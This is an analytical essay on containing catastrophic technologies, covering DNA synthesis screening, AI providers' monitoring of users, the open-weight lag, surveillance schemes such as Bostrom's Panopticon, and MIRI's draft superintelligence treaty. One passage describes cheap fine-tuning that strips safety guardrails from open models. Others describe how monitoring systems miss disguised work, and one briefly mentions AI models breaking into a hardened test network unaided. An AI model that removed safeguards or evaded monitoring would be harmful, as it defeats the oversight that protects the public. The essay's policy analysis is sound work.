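The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* sets out checks much like the American ones, but no company has to follow it. In August 2026, Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* reported that ministers were considering a law that might make screening compulsory. The EU's proposed Biotech Act, which the European Commission published in December 2025, would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, including makers of benchtop machines.

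### How much screening would stop

Most of the world has no such rules. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Researchers in 15 African countries said that their suppliers did little or no screening. Companies probably screen a larger share of orders than these figures suggest, because the largest companies, including China's BGI, belong to an industry group whose members promise to screen. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that rules for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, since foreign companies that want American customers would have to comply.

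Companies that do screen orders also make mistakes. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a made-up organisation with no laboratory ordered material that should have raised suspicion. Of 38 providers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry group.

The funder Sentinel Bio wants much better results by 2030. Its targets, set out in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), are for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of companies screened and 90 per cent of those stopped a dangerous order, a buyer who picked a company at random would have a 28 per cent chance of getting the material, and one who could try five companies would have an 81 per cent chance. If the first refusal always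 led to an arrest, the chance would stay at 28 per cent because the buyer could not try again. Prompt reporting therefore matters as much as accurate software, and so does keeping would-be attackers from finding out which companies are lax, which is another of Sentinel Bio's aims.

Even 28 per cent is very far from one miss in 800,000, the most that civilisation could tolerate if it faced 8,000 attackers who could each destroy it. But an attacker would need more than DNA, and few beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues could complete the laboratory work. Screening is also cheap. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent, although any such figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. Gronvall supports screening but considers it one tool among many, because people can alter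 the DNA of existing organisms without ordering a new one.

### Licences for people and laboratories

Licensing is more intrusive because it involves checking the person as well as the purchase. Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some biological laboratories, and licences for amateurs who experiment at home. The United States already requires laboratories that keep certain dangerous germs and toxins to register with the government, and the FBI checks the people who handle them.

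A licence keeps most people away from a dangerous technology, but it leaves access with people whom nobody suspects. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, whom the government had trusted to help defend against such attacks. He died before he could be tried, and a panel of scientists later said that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

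Licensing also depends on finding those who don't apply. Mehta and Hopkins mention an illegal laboratory that federal agents discovered near Las Vegas. Suppose 5,000 laboratories hold licences and 50 operate in secret. Inspectors visit every licensed laboratory each year but have a 10 per cent chance of finding each secret one. A secret laboratory would then operate for about ten years on average before inspectors found it, and inspecting the licensed ones more often would not shorten that time.

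### How AI developers watch their users

The developer of a closed AI model runs the model on its own computers, so it can decide who uses the model and see what they ask for. This gives the developer several ways to prevent misuse.

Developers can stage access to a powerful model, giving it to a few trusted organisations before everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected companies and maintainers of important software so that they could fix the flaws first. Developers can also ask for proof of identity. Since February 2026 OpenAI has run Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified users more help with security work. Both methods fail if a trusted user is malicious or loses control of an account.

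Developers also use automated systems to review conversations and pass the most worrying ones to people. If a service handles a billion conversations a day and its software flags one in 10,000, people would have 100,000 conversations to read each day. At five minutes each, that would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers.

A reviewer who finds something alarming can close the account, report the user to the police, or do both. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might tell the police when its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. A case it already had on file showed how much the wording of that standard matters.

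In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a young person in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, because of violent content. Employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, but the company decided the conversations did not show credible or imminent planning. In February 2026 the user killed eight people, most of them at a school. OpenAI then contacted the police, and later found the attacker had opened a second account. It lowered its threshold for reporting users to the police and said it would have reported the first account under the new rules.

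Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the killings. Police had already visited the attacker's home over concerns about mental health. But the automated system and the reviewers had both worked as intended, and the company didn't pass the information on because it didn't meet the threshold the company had set for reporting. The attacker's second account also shows how little a ban achieves without reliable identity checks.

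A lower threshold has a drawback too. Suppose reviewers see 100,000 worrying accounts in a year, ten of which belong to people who will kill. Under a strict rule, they might report 1,000 accounts to the police, including three of the ten. Under a looser rule, they might report 50,000, including nine. The police would then receive more than 5,000 reports for each killer instead of about 330, and might miss the important ones.

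### The open-weight lag

All of these controls work only if the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented hardware, where the developer cannot read the conversations, close the account or take the model back.

Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed models available to the public by about three months. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). If these gaps persist, a downloadable model that can break into AISI's Zero Energy network, as OpenAI's Astra models did, should appear between about March and July 2027.

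Users can remove the safeguards that developers build into an open-weight model. Nielsen describes Evo 2, an open model that the Arc Institute trained on the DNA of many species. The institute left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model performed very badly when researchers asked it for human viruses. But the institute warned that further training might undo this protection. In 2023, a group led by Esvelt showed that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open language model far more helpful with dangerous biology. Nielsen concludes that guardrails of this kind are not a serious approach to safety.

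The developer's monitoring therefore limits misuse of a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model acquires the same ability. Suppose 100 people a year try to misuse a new ability over the next ten years, and monitoring stops 99 per cent of the attempts it covers. If no open-weight model ever acquired the ability, about ten of the 1,000 attempts would get through. If one acquired it after three months, only the first 25 attempts would be monitored, and about 975 would get through. If it took seven months, about 942 would get through.

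Monitoring can still matter a great deal, because defenders have had the least time to prepare for the newest abilities. The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders can act. Three months is long enough to fix many software flaws, but past experience suggests it is much too short to develop and approve a new vaccine. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval for public use.

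Governments could try to lengthen the lag by forbidding developers to release the most capable models, but the leading open-weight developers are in China, so an American or European ban would not bind them. Governments could also control the hardware. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, considered requiring industrial-scale AI chips to get weekly authorisation from international bodies. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This would slow everyone at once without reading anybody's conversations, but it would do little about a model small enough to run on ordinary computers.

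### Making the world harder to harm

A society can defend itself without knowing who the attackers are. Nielsen compares this with how societies deal with fire. They make everything around a match safer rather than trying to make a match that can't burn down a house. This cost the United States about $940 per person in 2014. No city burned down that year, although around 3,300 Americans died in fires.

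Buterin turned this approach into a general programme, defensive acceleration (d/acc), in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argued that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as better protection against disease, secure software and tools for checking information. This is a version of differential technological development that relies mostly on building things. Buterin prefers it partly because a society that is easy to defend has less need for a powerful authority to keep order.

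Disease is the clearest example. Nielsen notes that high-security laboratory space costs only a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco, with both very roughly $1,000 per square foot, a comparison he thinks Carl Shulman made first. He takes this to mean that a rich society could afford to protect all its buildings if biological disasters became common or severe enough.

Much cheaper improvements could also help. In a well-mixed room, doubling the rate at which air is replaced or cleaned halves the concentration of virus. If fresh air replaces the air in a room twice an hour, and filters and ultraviolet lamps add the equivalent of ten more changes an hour, the concentration falls to one-sixth. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, two of them through shared indoor air. If those two infections fall in line with the concentration, they become 0.33. Each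 case then leads to 0.83 new ones, and the outbreak shrinks.

If only half of the indoor infections would have happened in improved buildings, each case still leads to 1.67 others, and the outbreak keeps growing. A more contagious disease could keep spreading even if every building were improved. If each person would normally infect six others, with the same proportion of infections indoors, each would still infect two. Cleaner air would then slow the spread, giving people more time to make vaccines, but would not stop it.

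Cleaner air would protect people from natural diseases and accidents as well as attacks, even if nobody had identified the germ. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat such resilience as one part of a system that also includes prevention, early detection, tracing the source of an attack, and response. Governments have started to pay for parts of this system. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments for using AI against biological threats. This one programme amounts to at most a little over £4 for each person in Britain.

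Several imperfect measures together can be much stronger than any one alone. Zakaria and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. If five independent measures each stop 90 per cent of attempts, only one attempt in 100,000 gets past all of them. Among 8,000 attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 8 per cent. A sixth independent measure, equally effective, would bring it below 1 per cent, which meets the standard of one miss in 800,000. But if one attacker in 1,000 could get past all six through a single shared weakness, such as a trusted job in the right laboratory, about eight of the 8,000 would succeed.

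### Technologies that may have no defence

Each of these measures applies to a particular kind of danger. Neither DNA screening nor clean air would stop a bomb or a computer virus, for example. Controls on research, supplies and laboratories would not stop a recipe for ruin that used common materials and knowledge that had already spread. Only defence would be left, and it would fail too if the recipe were dominant.

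Cost alone could make defence impractical. Suppose an individual could destroy a city with a device that cost $10,000, and a shield for one city cost $10 billion. The world has more than 500 cities with over a million people, and protecting 500 of them would cost $5 trillion, or roughly 4 per cent of a year's world output. Governments could perhaps afford that, but attackers would then choose smaller towns, and each new shield would cost a million times as much as the device it was meant to stop.

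An optimist could reply that people often fail to imagine a defence before they need one. After a fire destroyed most of the old City of London in 1666, Londoners rebuilt in brick and stone. Later generations added fire engines, hydrants and alarms, few of which anyone in 1666 could have foreseen. So the lack of a known defence is weak evidence that none is possible, particularly if AI speeds up the search for one.

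But London had a second chance because the fire stopped at the edge of the city, which would not happen on Nielsen's planet of magnesium sands. For a technology like that, the defence would have to be ready before the first attack, when nobody had yet seen the danger. If it was not ready, or could not exist, safety would depend on stopping everyone able and willing to start the fire.

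## Watching everyone and compelling every state

To stop an attacker whom nobody suspects, the police would have to notice the preparations and intervene in time. They couldn't know in advance whom to watch, so they would have to watch everyone. An attacker could work from any country, so every state would have to take part. Bostrom argues that only extremely effective policing and strong global governance would give civilisation a general ability to survive black balls. He considers this one reason in their favour, which people would have to weigh against others, and does not conclude that the world should build such a system.

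### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom calls his example the High-tech Panopticon, after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI uses hand movements, nearby objects and other clues to classify what the wearer is doing. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name on purpose, as a reminder of how else people could use the system.

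If the AI detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. The police may arrest anyone who refuses to stop after repeated warnings. People can take off the tag only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them.

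Encryption would not hide messages, because the cameras would record whatever people typed or read. But the tag would not show what an AI agent later did on a rented computer, so a system built today would have to monitor computers as well as people.

### What it would cost

Bostrom calculated that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of the system's cost. The table uses rounded figures for world output, and its purchasing-power column adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, which makes the world economy look larger.

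| | Yearly cost | Share of world GDP at market exchange rates | Share at purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, at $140 | $1.08 trillion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2026, at $140 | $1.16 trillion | just under 1% | 0.5% |
| 2026, at $180 | $1.49 trillion | 1.2% | 0.7% |

So the claim was true in 2019 only when measured at purchasing power. It is now true on both measures, unless the price has risen with American inflation, to about $180. Market rates better reflect the cost of cameras and chips, which sell at similar prices everywhere, while purchasing power better reflects the cost of local staff. In the poorest countries, yearly output is less than $500 per person, so $140 would be more than a quarter of it and richer countries would have to pay.

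A budget of $140 per person a year is 1.6 cents an hour, which has to cover the tag, the connection, the AI and the staff. Staff costs depend mostly on how often the AI raises a false alarm. If it did so once a month for each person, and an officer spent ten minutes on each alarm, the world would need about 9.2 million officers, one for every 900 people. At $20,000 a year each, they would cost about $22 of the $140. If the AI raised a false alarm once a day for each person, the world would need about 280 million officers, and their pay alone would be $5.6 trillion a year.

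Bostrom thinks that at $140 the system would plausibly save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. This reasoning assumes the system works as intended.

### What the system would need in order to work

The preparations have to be visible and look different from lawful work. In Bostrom's story of easy nukes, building the bomb might look much like repairing a window alarm. If the AI flagged everyone who handled glass, metal and batteries, it would constantly flag electricians and glaziers.

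Long preparations are much easier to catch. Suppose the AI has a 50 per cent chance of recognising an attacker's work on any given day. If the work takes 20 days and each day's chance is independent, only about one attacker in a million will escape notice. If it takes one afternoon, half will. This is the best argument that constant surveillance could reach the standard of one miss in 800,000, which no occasional check could meet. But the days may not be independent, because an attacker who has found a way to make the work look like cooking can use it on all 20 days.

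The response also has to be faster than the act. If the AI takes 1 minute to raise the alarm, an officer takes 10 to judge it and the police take 15 to arrive, the system can stop an act that takes six hours but not one that takes five minutes. In remote places the police might take hours to arrive.

Everyone would have to wear a working tag, with no exemptions. If 0.1 per cent of tags were broken or had flat batteries at any time, 8.3 million people would be unmonitored. If one person in a million would destroy the world, that group would include about eight of them. Attackers could also disable their own tags, so officers would have to treat every tag that stopped transmitting as an emergency. Soldiers, intelligence officers and weapons scientists would have good reasons to ask for exemptions, but some of them would be unusually well placed to carry out an attack.

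The officers would need monitoring too, since about nine of the 9.2 million would belong to the same one in a million. Bostrom has both AI and people monitor them. As an alternative, he suggests sending an anonymous version of each suspicious feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens and passing it to the authorities if at least ten are worried. If each person triggered one alarm a month, everyone would have to judge 1,200 feeds a year, which at ten minutes each would take over half an hour a day. If one citizen in five would recognise an attack in progress, the panel would still miss about one attack in 430.

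Officers also need to know what to look for in a feed. If the threat is a simple recipe for ruin, telling them could mean giving the recipe to 9.2 million people. Leaving the judgement to the AI would keep the recipe more secret, but then no person could check the AI's decisions.

If the system has to see the preparations, recognise them, confirm the alarm and intervene, an attack gets through when any one of these four stages fails. For the system to miss no more than one attempt in 800,000, each stage can fail only about once in 3.2 million attempts. To be 95 per cent sure that the system meets the one in 800,000 target, testers would have to stage about 2.4 million realistic attempts and see it stop every one.

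### What real surveillance has detected

No state has built anything like the High-tech Panopticon, but three have tried to watch very large populations.

| | Coverage | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| East Germany's Stasi, 1989 | 16 million people, through informers, opened letters and tapped telephones | About 91,000 full-time, one for every 180 people, plus 170,000 to 190,000 informers |
| US telephone-records programme, 2006 to 2015 | Records of most Americans' calls, but not what they said | 22 officials who could approve a search |
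| Xinjiang, China, from 2016 | About 25 million people, through cameras, checkpoints, phone searches and home visits | About 100,000 security jobs advertised in one year |

The Stasi put enormous effort into stopping people from leaving East Germany. By common estimates, about 40,000 people still escaped between the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961 and its fall in 1989, while courts imprisoned some 70,000 for trying or planning to. So more than a third of those who made a serious attempt succeeded. These figures leave out everyone who was too afraid to try, and border guards caught many of those who failed. But escaping usually took preparation, and the Stasi had about one officer or informer for every 60 people to watch for it. The state fell in 1989 even though the Stasi's informers had reported the growing unrest quite well.

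The American programme collected far more data with far fewer people. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) gives the fullest account of what it achieved. The board is an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism measures, with access to classified files. Telephone companies sent the National Security Agency (NSA) new records every day, showing who called whom, when and for how long, and the NSA kept them for five years. Analysts could search them only by starting from a number that one of 22 officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism.

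The search then spread outwards from that "seed" number. If each number had been in contact with 75 new ones, a three-step search would bring in more than 420,000 numbers. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012, so the board estimated that the results covered over 120 million numbers.

The programme produced few results. According to a government court filing quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread Section 215 Dragnet Document Dump Part II* (2013), the NSA passed on about 2,900 phone numbers between May 2006 and May 2009, which helped the FBI open 27 full investigations. The intelligence agencies later gave the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board 12 cases in which they thought the programme had contributed to a success. In five, the records helped to show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts. In seven, they added or confirmed details about known suspects, nearly always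 repeating what the FBI had found by other means. The records arguably helped to identify a new suspect in only one case, and that suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but was not planning an attack. The board knew of no plot that the programme had directly helped to discover or stop. The programme was running in April 2013, when two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon.

In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the board's chairman told Congress that the programme had shown "only minimal value". But *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze* recalls that the board split three to two on key findings about the programme's value. The board also accepted that intelligence work is cumulative, so a tool can be useful without supplying the decisive clue.

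In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one, in which the companies kept the records and searches could go only two steps. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that 14 court orders still produced 434 million records about more than 19 million numbers in one year. Setzer (2020) writes in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* that, between 2015 and 2019, two of 15 intelligence reports that drew on the records gave the FBI information it didn't already have. After one, the FBI checked a person and took no further action, and the other led to an investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019.

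Both programmes recorded contacts between people, not what anyone was doing, so they are weak evidence of how well cameras and AI would work. But a search that starts from a known suspect will not find someone who has no suspicious contacts, however many records the state collects.

China's system in Xinjiang comes closer to Bostrom's idea, because it flags people whom nobody has accused of anything. Its central database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combines data from all the sources in the table and lists people for officials to investigate. According to an official bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "re-education" and detained 706 as criminal suspects. About 10 million people lived in the area, so the platform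 flagged roughly one in 400. At the same rate, a worldwide system would flag about 20 million people a week.

Human Rights Watch studied a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from one prefecture in Xinjiang, and concluded that officials had detained most of them for lawful behaviour, such as studying the Quran or repeatedly switching off a phone. The Chinese government says the region has had no terrorist attack for years. Outsiders cannot check how many plots there were. Even if the claim is true, a state that locks up a large part of a population may prevent attacks without being able to tell who was planning one.

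None of these systems had AI that could interpret live video of everything a person did, so they are weak evidence about the best that such AI could achieve. But nothing in their records suggests that a state can find rare attackers with close to the required reliability, and the system with the broadest criteria for suspicion flagged enormous numbers of innocent people.

### Why build it before the danger appears

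Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build the system if a civilisation waited until somebody discovered a black ball. A worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build, and winning political support for it would also take time, but the warning might come only days or hours before the first attack. He imagines a laboratory publishing a paper in *Science*, and a blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use the result for mass destruction.

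Suppose that once a black ball is public, there is a 20 per cent chance each year that somebody uses it to end civilisation. If states then need 15 years to build the system, civilisation has a 3.5 per cent chance of surviving until the system is ready. If the system already exists and takes a week to switch on, the chance is 99.6 per cent.

Agreement between states could take even longer. Bostrom points out that throughout the Cold War everyone accepted that nuclear war was a real danger. Governments spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, and scrapping most of them would have saved money and reduced the risk, yet decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament. A worse danger might make states more willing to act, but he thinks it would be unwise to rely on this. He also mentions a more hopeful precedent, the treaty that phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer.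 With a black ball, governments might also be unable to explain the danger without spreading the knowledge behind it.

He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. Its designers could make abuse harder by requiring several independent bodies to approve each use and by showing officials only the information they needed. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. A standby system would still make oppression easier.

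Two things weaken the timing argument. If the chance of discovering a black ball is 1 per cent a year, there is a 60 per cent chance that none will appear within 50 years, in which case the world will have lived with the apparatus all that time for nothing. A system on standby would also be hard to trust. Engineers could not train it to recognise a danger that nobody had described, and nobody would know how often it failed until it ran at full strength. The 99.6 per cent figure is based on the system working perfectly from the first day.

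### One state outside the system

If one person in a million wants to end civilisation, a country of 10 million people that refused to join would contain about ten of them. If nobody watched them and each had a 10 per cent chance of success, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. Attackers from elsewhere could also move there. Bostrom argues that even if the country were free and well governed, with a constitution that protected privacy, other states would see it as they see a failed state that shelters pirates, only far more dangerous.

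Persuasion alone is unlikely to get every state to join. If each of about 195 countries independently had a 99 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all would join is 14 per cent. The world might survive a few holdouts if the weapon destroyed one city at a time, but if a single use could end civilisation, somebody would have to compel any holdouts to join. There are broadly three ways to do so.

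States could sign a treaty that lets inspectors check whether each member is enforcing the rules, and they could punish states that break it or stay out. This builds on existing arms control, but it is slow, and a member can change its mind. A world authority with forces of its own could act without waiting for consent. To deal with a "safe first strike", Bostrom imagines such an authority ordering every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and perhaps keeping an arsenal itself in case one of them rebuilt. Alternatively, one superpower could become strong enough to impose the system on everybody else in an emergency. He notes that this would protect civilisation from the black ball even if it was not legitimate, but he doesn't claim that it would be desirable.

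Nuclear weapons are an obstacle to all three. Nine states have them. If one tried to compel the other eight, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, there would be a 34 per cent chance that at least one would refuse. Trying to force a nuclear power to submit could start the kind of war the system was supposed to prevent.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed current plan for compelling states to give up a technology concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide halt, published a draft agreement of 15 articles. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain that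 the agreement is meant to stop even well-meaning developers from building such a system, mainly because they fear nobody could control it.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would carry out inspections. The rules would depend mainly on how many arithmetic operations developers use to train a model and how many specialised chips they have in one place.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
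|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 leading AI chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that would make general AI much more capable, or cheating easier | Controlled or banned |
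| Specialised AI, for example for medical diagnosis or driving | Allowed |

The strict limit is so low that by 2025 about 30 models had already used more than ten times as many operations as it allows. The limit of 16 chips, which together then cost about $500,000, makes secret training slow. One such chip, Nvidia's H100, can do about 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one.

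Inspectors would have a much easier task than the officers of the High-tech Panopticon. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most advanced machines all come from one Dutch firm, ASML. Intelligence agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so investigators could interview them rather than watch everybody. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that telling harmless research from dangerous research would be harder.

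Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), any member could request an inspection at short notice, and a member accused of cheating would have five days to respond. Penalties would start with extra monitoring and sanctions. If everything else failed, or in an emergency, members could launch limited cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence, including those of states that never signed. The MIRI Technical Governance Team compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition.

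Cheating by the United States or China would be the hardest case. They are the only initial members of the council that runs the agreement, and it decides unanimously, so either could presumably block a ruling against itself. The other would have to rely on its own intelligence-gathering and the threat to leave or to use force. A member can also withdraw openly with 12 months' notice. The other members would use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence, but they could hardly force a nuclear superpower to give up its chips.

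The ban on research is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they would rather not need it. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, in about three and a half to four and a half years, a single home computer could train whatever 16 of these chips could train today. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers, which the researchers consider wrong and possibly unworkable. So a treaty that controls only hardware would gradually turn into surveillance of everyone, unless it also banned the research that produces better methods.

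The draft may already be partly out of date. It aims to halt development before dangerous models exist, but in the year since it was written, OpenAI's Astra models have broken into a hardened test network without help. Scher and colleagues warn that if a dangerous model does exist, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. A limit on training would not stop people from using a model they have already downloaded.

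A halt by one country would achieve little. In 2025 the researchers thought that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only these two countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign, though this may be starting to change. In September, Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on US and British bills to ban superintelligence. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) quotes a June statement by Anthropic that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. But it also quotes Senator Bernie Sanders saying in April that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat.

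### How long enforcement would have to last

The draft treaty is meant to be temporary. Its supporters would lift the restrictions once researchers had, among other things, a track record of solving AI control problems for several years, which they think could take decades. The High-tech Panopticon's surveillance would have to be permanent if nobody ever developed an affordable defence.

Few institutions last that long. If enforcement had a 0.5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have an 86 per cent chance of lasting 30 years, 61 per cent of lasting a century and 0.7 per cent of lasting 1,000 years. For a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, its chance of collapse each year could be no more than about 1 in 100,000. A treaty that allows a few decades for research is therefore a far more realistic aim than a police system that must never fail.

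Settling other planets would make permanent enforcement harder still. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so officers on Earth could not intervene there in time, and the settlers would need their own officers and police. Settlements around other stars would in practice be free to opt out. Even the nearest star is more than four light years away, so Earth would take over four years to find out that settlers there had abandoned the rules, and any force it sent would take far longer to arrive.

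How much that matters depends on the danger. A disease that wiped out one distant settlement would probably not reach the others, so spreading out would protect humanity without any common police. But if people could trigger vacuum decay, or build machines that copied themselves and spread between the stars, one settlement could destroy the rest. If each of 100 settlements had a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing such a disaster for a century, the chance that all of them would succeed would be about 90 per cent. A civilisation facing such dangers would need reliable enforcement in every settlement from the day the founders left, because nobody could impose it afterwards.

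## Whether the means of coercion would be the greater danger

A police system that could stop every attacker on Earth could also stop every protester, and whoever ran it would be very hard to remove from power. Bostrom accepts this and lists several other objections to surveillance and global governance. He says the strength of the case for them depends on how probable the vulnerable world hypothesis is. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone else. People who thought their every word was recorded might become bland and cautious. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, people would have no other country in which to try something better.

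### Weighing devastation against tyranny

Coercion is worth having only if:

fall in the chance of devastation × badness of devastation > rise in the chance of lasting tyranny × badness of tyranny + everyday costs

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that within a century somebody discovers a technology with which one person could end civilisation, and that 8,000 people would then try to use it. In that case, civilisation ends unless the system is in place and the police stop all 8,000. Let devastation and lasting tyranny each count as 100 units of harm. The system makes tyranny 3 percentage points more likely, which adds 3 units of expected harm, and the everyday burden of living under the system adds 1 more. This total of 4 units applies whether or not the technology ever appears.

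| Attempts that the police miss | Chance of stopping all 8,000 | Benefit in units | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% | practically 0 | −4 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 20% | 2 | −2 |
| 1 in 8,700 | 40% | 4 | 0 |
| 1 in 80,000 | 90% | 9 | +5 |
| 1 in 800,000 | 99% | 9.9 | +5.9 |

Whether the system leaves people better off depends on how often the police fail. A force that missed only one attempt at misuse in 1,000 would be exceptionally good by ordinary standards, but here it would leave people worse off than having no system at all, because they would bear all of the system's burdens and get almost no protection.

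Other inputs can reverse the result too. Even with one miss in 800,000, the system would not be worth having if it made tyranny 9 percentage points more likely instead of 3, or if the chance of the technology appearing were below about 4 per cent. If a disaster killed 15 per cent of humanity and the survivors rebuilt, it might be only a quarter as bad as a tyranny that never ended. The best system in the table would then do 2.5 units of good and 4 of harm. But if the disaster were extinction, many people would prefer the tyranny, because its subjects would be alive and might one day be free.

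### What surveillance does to the people under it

The everyday harms are the part of this comparison that researchers have come closest to measuring. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied the lasting effects of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. They compared similar neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a Stasi district border. District offices had some freedom to decide how heavily to recruit, so these counties could have very different numbers of informers. The economists used only the part of the difference that came from district policy, because the Stasi may also have recruited more informers where people were already discontented.

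Long after reunification, people in counties that the Stasi had watched more heavily trusted strangers and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, spent more time unemployed and were less likely to work for themselves. Every county in the study belonged to the same dictatorship, so the comparison shows only the effect of having more informers. The full effect of living in a police state was probably larger.

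In East Germany, heavier surveillance reduced trust, which counts against Bostrom's suggestion that effective social control could create a climate of trust. Part of the reason may be that the informers were colleagues, friends and sometimes spouses. Surveillance by machines would not involve that kind of betrayal, but nobody knows whether people would trust each other more under it.

Much lighter surveillance also seems to change behaviour. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet and telephone data the agency was collecting. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism then fell by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on how he measured the change, although reading them was legal. He found no comparable fall for less sensitive subjects. Later that year the writers'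 organisation PEN America surveyed 520 American writers, of whom 16 per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. The writers who answered may have been unusually worried, but their work also depends on speaking freely.

Very few of these readers and writers can have had an analyst look at their records. They were reacting to the knowledge that an analyst could. A system that left most of its powers unused might therefore have much of the same effect.

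### Why a world tyranny might not end

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that totalitarian governments have ended in only a few ways. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and Maoist China softened after their founding leaders died and less committed successors took over. Rich, free countries nearby also made it harder for officials and citizens to believe that their system was better. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours. New technology could also make succession less of a threat to it, for example by extending a leader's life or screening future officials for loyalty.

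Caplan put the chance that such a government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more at 5 per cent. He put it at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. He admitted that these were guesses. If they are roughly right, uniting the world under one government would raise the risk of lasting tyranny far more than better surveillance cameras would.

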